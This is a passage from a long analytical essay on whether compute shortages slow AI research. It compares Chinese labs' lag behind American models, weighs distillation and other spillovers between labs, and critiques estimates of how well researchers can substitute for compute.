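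Liang's estimate fits poorly with the table above, in which V3 and R1 needed less compute than their American counterparts. DeepSeek may have caught up quickly after Liang made the estimate, or he may have overestimated the efficiency of closed labs. His opinion is still an informed one, because he knew DeepSeek's own figures exactly. He described a lab with less compute as also having worse algorithms, as the research equation would predict.

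Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai (also called Zhipu), said more recently that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. This is weaker evidence about research, since the gap could widen just because American labs train larger models. Leaders of Chinese labs may also stress their lack of chips to explain disappointing results or to win government support.

Outside analysts agree that DeepSeek is short of chips. Shan and Patel wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (October 2026) that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and would probably rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. DeepSeek has since published the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

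In June, Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers do well at inference (running a finished model) but struggle with training. Serving customers on Huawei's chips could still help DeepSeek's research by freeing more of its Nvidia chips for experiments.

### The lag since R1

DeepSeek has come closest to the frontier with R1. For each model in the next table, the lag is the time since an American model first scored at least as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column shows how far the model was from the best American model on the day of its release.

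| Model | Release | Score | Lag in months | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | 14 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 3.5 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (August version) | August 2026 | 155.2 | 6 | 7.3 |

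DeepSeek's lag fell sharply to one month with R1, grew to more than eight months by April 2026 and then shrank a little. DeepSeek therefore seems to be catching up if the series starts with V2, but falling behind if it starts with R1. For all Chinese labs together, Epoch AI calculated an average lag of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Its minimum is longer than R1's lag because it uses a different method.

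The lag estimate for any single model is imprecise. The August version of V4-Pro beat GPT-5.2 Pro by a tenth of a point, and a slightly lower score would have made its lag eight months instead of six. The 90% interval for Kimi K3's score is consistent with a lag of three to seven months. Measuring the lag at release also shows each lab at its best. The day before Kimi K3 came out, the best Chinese model in the index was about seven months behind.

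Estimates of how far V4-Pro is behind the frontier vary a lot with the benchmarks used. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), an American government body, tested it on nine benchmarks and put it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. That agrees with the index. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4-Pro looked only two months behind.

V4-Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points on three tests that DeepSeek's report had left out, two of which use private questions. V4-Pro solved 44% of CAISI's private programming tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 78%, but on a published mathematics contest they scored 97% and 100%. Labs can prepare for public tests, and on an easy test even a much better model can score only slightly higher. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models in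 the same month.

Kimi K3 shows the same pattern. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but Opus 4.8 is slightly ahead on Epoch AI's index. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of hacking skills, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The choice of test can also reverse the result. CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking only modestly better than DeepSeek-V3.1, while Epoch AI's index puts the two models about seven points apart.

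Moonshot released its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as Kimi K3 with further post-training. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that it came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index and would cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to 3. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026), however, puts it 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. The last two reports may use different reference models, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of about 47 would be 3 points below Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 below the top score of 58.

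Kimi K3.1 Pro did much better on hacking tasks than its predecessor. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, finds that it performed about as well on three new tests as an Anthropic model from June, which is about four months older. The institute had estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind on such tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

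### Did the lag follow the compute gap?

If less compute means slower progress, the Chinese lag should grow when American labs pull further ahead in compute. Nobody has good enough data on the compute gap over time to check this. OpenAI's compute fleet grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, but DeepSeek and Moonshot publish no comparable figures. Epoch AI suggested in April 2026 that building huge American data centres could widen the gap in the near term, and thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years.

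Training compute is better documented, and it barely rose at several Chinese labs during 2025. Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek's V3, 4.4 × 10^24 for Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and 4.2 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi K2 Thinking came out a little over ten months after V3 and scored 13 points higher, and its use of about a quarter more compute can explain only a small part of that gain. Better methods and data must account for most of it, whether Moonshot developed them itself or took them from others. So a lab with little compute can improve its algorithms quickly, at least while it can learn from stronger labs.

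In 2026, by contrast, some of the catching up came from larger models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-V4. Its successor, which has the same base, uses 104 billion parameters for each token, compared with 37 billion in DeepSeek-V3, so each training token takes 2.8 times as many operations. Part of Kimi K3's short lag therefore reflects more training compute rather than better algorithms. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) relays a report that DeepSeek is also training a larger model, with 2 trillion parameters, and plans one with 8 trillion.

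Chip shortages may now be slowing these efforts. EconoTimes reported in late November that American restrictions could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 from November into 2027 and stretch the time between Moonshot's major releases from six months to a year or more. If that happens, the lag in released models will grow, but it won't be clear whether the shortage slowed the research or only the final training runs.

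A large supply of chips doesn't guarantee a shorter lag either. By one index that EconoTimes cites, Moonshot matched a closed American model within 93 days, while Amazon, one of the world's largest data centre owners, took 177 days to match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI finds that the best models gained about 6 points a year on its index before reasoning models arrived and about 14 points a year afterwards. A seven-month lag therefore meant a gap of 3.5 points at the old pace and means a gap of 8 at the new one. DeepSeek-V2 was 14 months behind but only 3 points below the best American model, because the frontier had hardly moved since GPT-4. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found open models only four months behind on average, but 8 points below the frontier. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain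 that many points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Chinese labs kept a steady lag while progress at the frontier more than doubled in speed, so they must have sped up as much as the leaders did. This would be hard to explain if their research had depended only on their own chips, because their training compute grew so little in 2025. It is much easier to explain if a good part of their progress came from the leaders, through published ideas, hired researchers or the outputs of American models.

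These measurements cover only released models. Heim and Huang pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic keep some of their best capabilities private, so the real lag is probably longer than the measured one. It could also have grown without outsiders noticing, if American labs now wait longer before releasing their models.

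## Copying, hiring and distillation between labs

AI labs read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and train models on the outputs of other labs' models. Economists use the word spillover for a gain that one company gets from another's research without paying for it. Spillovers let a lab with few chips improve quickly by using what a richer lab learned from its experiments. This makes it hard to tell, by comparing labs' rates of progress, how much each lab's own compute contributed.

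### Papers, open models and people

Copying a published method takes less work than developing it, because the reader doesn't have to repeat the failed experiments behind it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, also describes two approaches that didn't work, including the kind of tree search that DeepMind used in its Go program AlphaGo. Other labs that read the paper can skip those experiments too. Open models make copying easier still, since other labs can download them, study them and continue training from them.

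Secret methods can still leave with employees. A researcher who changes jobs may remember which of a hundred experiments worked, which may have cost the old employer millions of dollars in compute to find out. Epoch AI notes that researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, a French lab with much less compute, but also in the other direction. Richer labs pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for purchasing power. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Hiring spreads ideas between labs, but it probably doesn't favour the ones with less compute.

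Nobody has measured how large these spillovers are between AI labs. Epoch AI cites a study of companies working on similar technologies, in which a 10% rise in the other companies' R&D raised a company's market value by 2–3%. Epoch AI doubts that an effect of this size could make up for a tenfold gap in compute. The figure is only a loose guide, because market value isn't the same as research output.

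### Rebuilding a result once it is known to be possible

Epoch AI also describes a "four minute mile" effect, named after the running barrier that many athletes broke soon after the first one did. Once a lab announces a breakthrough, its competitors know the goal is reachable and put much more effort into it, even if the lab has published few details.

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is a well-documented example. DeepMind presented its results at a conference in late 2020 but only outlined the method. In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) list five features of AlphaFold 2 that they knew about, such as its use of attention. They tried many ways of combining these features and added an idea of their own. They published the resulting program, RoseTTAFold, about seven months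 after the conference, on the same day as DeepMind's full paper.

On the conference's test proteins, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10^21 operations to train, about half as many as AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues had little more than a list of AlphaFold 2's main components to work from, but their model beat those of every group in the contest except DeepMind. Their chips had too little memory to train on large proteins whole, and they suspected that hardware limits might explain part of the remaining gap.

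Other labs matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, even sooner. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. R1 scored about the same as the December version of o1 on the AIME mathematics contest (79.8% against 79.2%), somewhat lower on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond (71.5% against 75.7%) and much lower on a test of factual recall (30.1% against 47.0%). R1 needed about a tenth of o1's estimated training compute.

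Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic rebuilt the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, didn't come out until February 2025, so release dates can make copying look months slower than it was. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so counting from the announcement makes every follower look faster than it was.

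A lab that already had a strong base model needed relatively little compute to copy o1. In an article written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. DeepSeek's reasoning training for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, used only reinforcement learning. It took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining and raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%.

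The method didn't work on small models, though. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which didn't improve meaningfully on AIME. It saw large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. A lab that could afford only small models might have known how o1 worked and still failed to reproduce it.

### How much compute distillation saves

Distillation copies a model's abilities but not its developer's training methods. In the original method, a "student" model learns the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all these probabilities, so competitors train on the text the models write.

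DeepSeek tested distillation on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models by fine-tuning them on 800,000 examples generated with R1. The last column of the table compares each Qwen2.5 model's pretraining compute with R1's total of 4 × 10^24 operations. The pretraining figures are based on the 18 trillion training tokens that Alibaba reported.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Training compute relative to R1 |
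|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 0.9 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 0.4 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 0.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 0.04 |

How much compute distillation seems to save depends on the test. The 7B student distilled from R1, using a fifth of R1's compute, scored less than 5 points below it on the mathematics questions of MATH-500 but 22 points below it on GPQA Diamond. The smallest student scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, but was 16 points behind GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond.

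The distillation step itself took very little compute. At about 5,000 tokens per example, the training set contained 4 billion tokens, and one pass through it takes the 32B model about 8 × 10^20 operations, a five-thousandth of R1's compute. DeepSeek also trained the same 32B base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and that version reached only 47.0% on AIME. But none of the distilled models matched R1, and DeepSeek concluded that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

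Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation cuts compute several-fold, but less than tenfold, across a broad range of tasks. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper bound on what distillation saved. Another piece of evidence is that human voters preferred the full GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although OpenAI's mini models do worse on tasks that need a lot of knowledge.

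Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that when a teacher model already exists, distillation beats ordinary pretraining up to a level of compute that rises with the student's size. If a lab also has to train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary pretraining is the better choice. Compute estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher, as they did for Nvidia's Minitron, so a lab that distils a competitor's model appears to have made algorithmic progress even if it has discovered nothing.

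The saving may be shrinking as reinforcement learning takes up more of training. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at Zyphra, which itself distils, describes distilled data as mostly a way to get a model started on a new kind of problem. Most of the gains then come from reinforcement learning, in which the model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's. A lab can even start without distilled reasoning, as R1-Zero shows, though less efficiently.

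### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

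Anthropic argued that much of these Chinese labs' rapid progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, so people are wrong to treat it as evidence that export controls don't work. If Anthropic is right, the fact that Chinese labs are close to the frontier is weaker evidence against the value of compute than it seems. Anthropic supports export controls and competes with these labs, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

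In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to have mattered. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax and Moonshot together could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is far more than the 20 billion tokens in a similar training set for Olmo 3, and enough to improve a model meaningfully. Lambert still doubts that distillation was crucial to the Chinese labs' post-training, partly because turning another model's outputs into a better model is itself a research problem.

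In their September 2026 advisory *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and said DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure was misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data.

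The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out more than six months after the original R1. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, in which case the list is little evidence of how DeepSeek first caught up with o1.

The advisory also states that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 probably came out too late to have affected Kimi K3, and adds that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher.

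DeepSeek says in its R1 paper that it did not deliberately use OpenAI's outputs to pretrain V3, R1's base model, but acknowledges that some web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. So a lab can pick up a competitor's work without querying its models. As a further check, DeepSeek applied its reinforcement learning to a Qwen model that Alibaba had released before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version, which suggests that the method can teach reasoning without examples from o1.

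China's commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral, common practice, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also pointed out that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese labs. The foreign ministry dismissed the US advisory on distillation too, as Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

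In November, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use, based on its review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train a Qwen model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original research.

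Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official said the US government considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

If algorithms improve 6x a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a threefold saving from distillation is worth about seven months of progress, and a tenfold saving about 15. Chinese labs have been about seven months behind on average, so without a threefold saving their lag might roughly double. Distillation would then be important, but most of their progress would still need another explanation. This rough calculation assumes that Chinese labs get the full benefit despite restricted access, and that they keep distilling newer models as the frontier advances.

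### Two labs that share ideas

A simple example shows how spillovers can hide the effect of compute. Suppose a leader with a lot of compute makes its algorithms 4 times as efficient every year. A follower with less compute would manage only 2 times on its own, but it also copies half of the leader's lead each year. Half of a lead here means half of its doublings, so copying half of a fourfold lead gives the follower an extra factor of two. If the leader is ahead by a factor G at the start of the year, the follower improves that year by a factor of

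2 × G^0.5

The two labs start with equally good algorithms.

| Year | Leader's lead at the start of the year | Follower's gain from its own research | Follower's gain from copying | Follower's total gain | Leader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0× | 2× | 1.0× | 2.0× | 4× |
| 2 | 2.0× | 2× | 1.4× | 2.8× | 4× |
| 3 | 2.8× | 2× | 1.7× | 3.4× | 4× |
| 4 | 3.4× | 2× | 1.8× | 3.7× | 4× |
| 5 | 3.7× | 2× | 1.9× | 3.8× | 4× |
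| Long run | 4.0× | 2× | 2.0× | 4.0× | 4× |

The follower's own research never speeds up, but by the fourth year the follower improves almost as fast as the leader. Estimates of training compute are too imprecise for outsiders to tell the follower's 3.7x from the leader's 4x, even though the leader's own research produces twice as many doublings a year as the follower's.

Under the research equation, growth rates converge because the leader has to look for harder ideas. With copying, they converge even if ideas never get harder. In both cases, the effect of compute remains visible in the size of the lead. If the leader improves by a factor a each year, the follower by b on its own, and the follower copies a share s of the lead, the lead settles at

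(a/b)^(1/s)

In the example this is 4, or one year of the leader's progress.

But even a perfect measurement of the lead wouldn't show how good the follower's own research is. A follower that discovers nothing and copies the whole lead every year also ends up improving 4x a year and staying a factor of four behind. So does one that improves 2.8x a year on its own and copies a quarter of the lead each year. Telling them apart would require data on where each lab's methods came from.

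Compute may also help a lab copy other labs' advances. DeepSeek needed fairly large models to get reinforcement learning to work, and Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. If more research compute let the follower in the example copy three quarters of the lead instead of half, the lead would shrink from 4x to 2.5x even if the follower discovered nothing more itself.

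### Borrowing from open labs

Ideas also flow from open labs to closed ones. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have built on Chinese open models. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia, gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American lab that pretrained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot's open release made this legal, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to train competing models.

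This flow can make compute look more useful than it is. Suppose the leader in the example gains another factor of 1.4 a year from methods that open labs publish, and so improves 5.7x a year instead of 4x. The follower still copies half of the lead and eventually improves 5.7x a year as well, but the lead settles at 8x instead of 4x. Attributing the whole lead to the leader's larger research budget would be a mistake, because part of it comes from other labs' discoveries.

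### If labs share less

Closed labs are trying to make copying harder. Google stopped showing users the full reasoning of its Gemini models, probably because it feared distillation, according to Lambert. Anthropic is developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training other models, and the American agencies recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers. A lab could also offer its best models only inside its own products or use them only internally.

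If such measures cut the share that the follower copies from a half to a quarter, its yearly gain would drop at once from 4x to 2.8x. It would then slowly return to 4x as the lead grew towards 16x, or two years of the leader's progress. If copying stopped altogether, the follower would improve 2x a year and the leader's advantage would double every year. A sudden loss of access would therefore show how fast the follower can improve on its own.

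People who follow the Chinese labs disagree about how much losing access to American models would slow them. The Zyphra researcher doesn't expect much of a slowdown. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs more than big technology companies, which have plenty of their own data. If Washington is right that distillation is the main reason for the Chinese labs' progress, the slowdown should be large and lasting.

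Keeping the best models internal would make this experiment harder to interpret, because outsiders measure only released models. If the leader in the example held each model back for six months, its released models would at first be only 2x ahead of the follower's, although its real lead would still be 4x. The leader could also use its unreleased models to train smaller ones for release, as Lambert thinks Anthropic once did when a mid-sized Claude Sonnet overtook the larger Opus. Outsiders who counted only the smaller model's training compute would then overestimate the efficiency of the leader's algorithms too.

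## Estimates of whether researchers can stand in for compute

Because labs copy from one another, a lab's rate of progress is weak evidence of how much its own compute contributed. Another approach is to look at how labs divide their budgets between researchers and chips. If good researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, a lab with little compute can keep up by hiring. Otherwise, the extra researchers will mostly wait for experiments to finish.

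### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input replaces another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-conscious lab raises its compute per researcher by σ%.

Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. If σ is 2, the cheapest way to do a given amount of research now uses four times as much compute per researcher, so spending on compute doubles relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, it uses only 1.4 times as much compute per researcher, so spending on compute falls by about 30% relative to wages. If σ is 1, compute per researcher doubles, which offsets the lower price, and the budget shares stay the same.

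Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula with this property for research input R, where K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight of compute:

R = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 it becomes the simpler formula used earlier, K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table shows how research input changes when a lab adds researchers but no compute, if the two inputs start with equal weight.

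| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× | no limit |

If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research output, however many researchers a lab has. The exact value of σ makes a moderate difference for a tenfold increase in staff and a very large one for the thousandfold increase that AI systems working as researchers might bring.

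### Three conditions for runaway progress

Whitfill and Wu put this formula into the research equation and ask what would happen if AI systems could do everything that human researchers do. Each such system takes a certain amount of compute to run, so better algorithms let a lab run more copies on the same chips, and the extra copies look for still better algorithms. Progress runs away if this loop makes algorithms improve faster and faster on fixed hardware. The condition depends on σ:

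| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for runaway progress |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

Here φ again describes how past progress affects later progress, and λ describes how much research speeds up when input grows. If σ is below 1, extra copies eventually add nothing, so progress can accelerate explosively only if every improvement makes the next one much easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion. If σ equals 1, more copies always help, but only in proportion to labour's weight. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute entirely, and labour's weight no longer matters.

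Whether progress runs away can depend on whether σ is above 1 or exactly 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated the return to R&D, λ/(1−φ), from counts of published papers in three fields of AI. Its central estimates were above 1, which is enough for runaway progress if σ is above 1. It also estimated from OpenAI's 2024 budget that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending. If σ is exactly 1, this divides the effective return by three and puts all the estimates below 1.

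### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. They report 27 firm-years, although the date ranges they list add up to 25.

Much of the data is rough. The staff counts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include people who don't do research. Wages come from the financial statements of DeepMind and, for its early years, OpenAI. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps with job postings, salary websites and news reports. They calculated the price of compute by dividing the rental rates of the chips each lab was probably using by the chips' speed.

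They assume that each lab buys the cheapest combination of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. The formula for R then implies

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r)

where H is the number of staff, w the wage and r the price of a unit of compute. The slope of this line is σ. Each lab gets its own constant, to allow for permanent differences between them. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over these years, and compute per employee grew even faster than its relative price fell. The estimate is 2.58, which would make researchers and compute easy to exchange.

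The second version replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, meaning experiments large enough to show what would work in its biggest model. As explained earlier, this number is research compute divided by training compute, times a factor x for how well small runs predict large ones. The price of one such experiment rises with the size of the final training run, even while chips get cheaper. The equation becomes

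ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r) + (1−σ) · ln(T)

where T is training compute. This time the estimate is −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different data and methods. The table gives standard errors in brackets.

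| Data and method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Only 2020 and later | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Correction using local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

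The first column doesn't support Whitfill and Wu's description of the results as qualitatively similar in every case. With different compute prices, the estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1 that decides which condition for runaway progress applies. When only the years since 2020 are included, the estimate is too imprecise to place above or below 1. The second column varies much less, but for a reason that has little to do with research.

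### What the regressions measure

Neither regression includes a measure of algorithmic progress. A direct test would compare algorithmic improvements at labs with more compute and fewer researchers to those at labs with the opposite mix. Whitfill and Wu instead infer whether researchers can replace compute from how much of each labs bought, so their estimates are only as reliable as the assumption that labs chose the cheapest mix for research.

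They also had no yearly data on research compute. A press report had put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, so they applied that ratio to every lab in every year. Denain and Wu later estimated that final runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, which implies that OpenAI spent more than nine times as much on research compute as on final runs. The press report probably counted many experimental runs as training.

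The ratio of research compute to training compute changes over time, so the constant in the regression can't absorb the error from assuming a fixed ratio, as it would if the ratio were always wrong by the same factor. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 in a year when its R&D compute spending nearly doubled. Under a fixed ratio, its research compute would appear to have fallen.

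The fixed ratio also changes the meaning of the first estimate. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the regression measures how training compute per employee grew as chips became cheaper. Labs had a good reason to train larger models even if compute could not replace researchers, because larger models are better. The estimate of 2.58 may therefore reflect the demand for large models more than how research works.

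The second regression has a more serious problem. Replacing K with T/3 turns it into

ln(T) − ln(3) − ln(H) = constant + b · ln(w/r) + d · ln(T)

where b is the number that Whitfill and Wu read as σ. Training compute is now on both sides. Imagine a lab that had exactly 100 employees throughout. The equation would fit perfectly with d = 1 and b = 0, whatever happened to wages and chip prices, and the analyst would conclude that researchers can't replace compute at all. The true σ could be 0, 1 or 5.

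Real labs hired people, so the result doesn't have to be exactly zero. But moving the terms around shows that b depends only on how the number of staff varied with relative wages at a given level of training compute:

ln(H) = constant − b · ln(w/r) + (1−d) · ln(T)

The estimate of −0.10 means that a lab had about 1% more staff when its relative wages were 10% higher. This is almost no evidence about experiments, because under the fixed ratio the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. The second regression also seems to fit very well, explaining 98% of the variation compared with 86% for the first, but this is partly because training compute is on both sides of it.

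Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that they are in effect holding the number of frontier experiments constant and that this estimate "could be badly wrong". In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive and said it was still unclear whether research needs more experimental compute as training runs grow. Whitfill and Wu's study shows how much depends on that question, but neither of its numbers is a reliable estimate of σ.

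### Davidson's case against a compute bottleneck

Most of the debate has relied on arguments and on comparisons with other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to an estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between workers and machines in American manufacturing is 0.7. If researchers and compute are weighted equally, a σ of about 0.7 means that even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold without more compute. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replied that such figures are a weak guide to AI research and probably too low.

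Some of Davidson's objections concern how economists get these figures. They typically observe workplaces where the ratio of labour to machines varies about twofold, which gives little idea of what a thousandfold change would do. They also tend to measure what happens soon after the ratio changes. A factory that suddenly has twice as many workers will use them badly at first, and may reorganise over the following years. Estimates over longer periods are usually closer to 1. Davidson expects AI researchers that think quickly to reorganise their work in days or weeks.

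The estimates also cover only increases in the number of researchers, not in their skill. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. This is only a guess by a few people, but more skill could plausibly relieve a shortage of compute in ways that more researchers can't, because better researchers choose more informative experiments and stop hopeless ones earlier.

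Davidson's most important argument is that research needs experiments rather than compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can use the same chips to run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability.

This argument also affects Whitfill and Wu's first estimate, because it means experiments became cheaper faster than compute did. If algorithmic efficiency doubled each time the price of compute halved relative to wages, a measured slope of 2.58 would correspond to a true σ of about 1.8. Faster algorithmic progress would bring the estimate closer to 1 but never below it.

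Davidson also considers the low ceilings implausible in themselves. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as optimising every part of the training process, Davidson doubts that the ceiling is below ten times today's speed, and leans against one below 30 times. But the two sides disagree about how high the ceiling is, so this is an informed opinion rather than independent evidence. A related argument is that labs need only one route to better AI that doesn't depend on large experiments, and will switch to whichever route uses their labour best.

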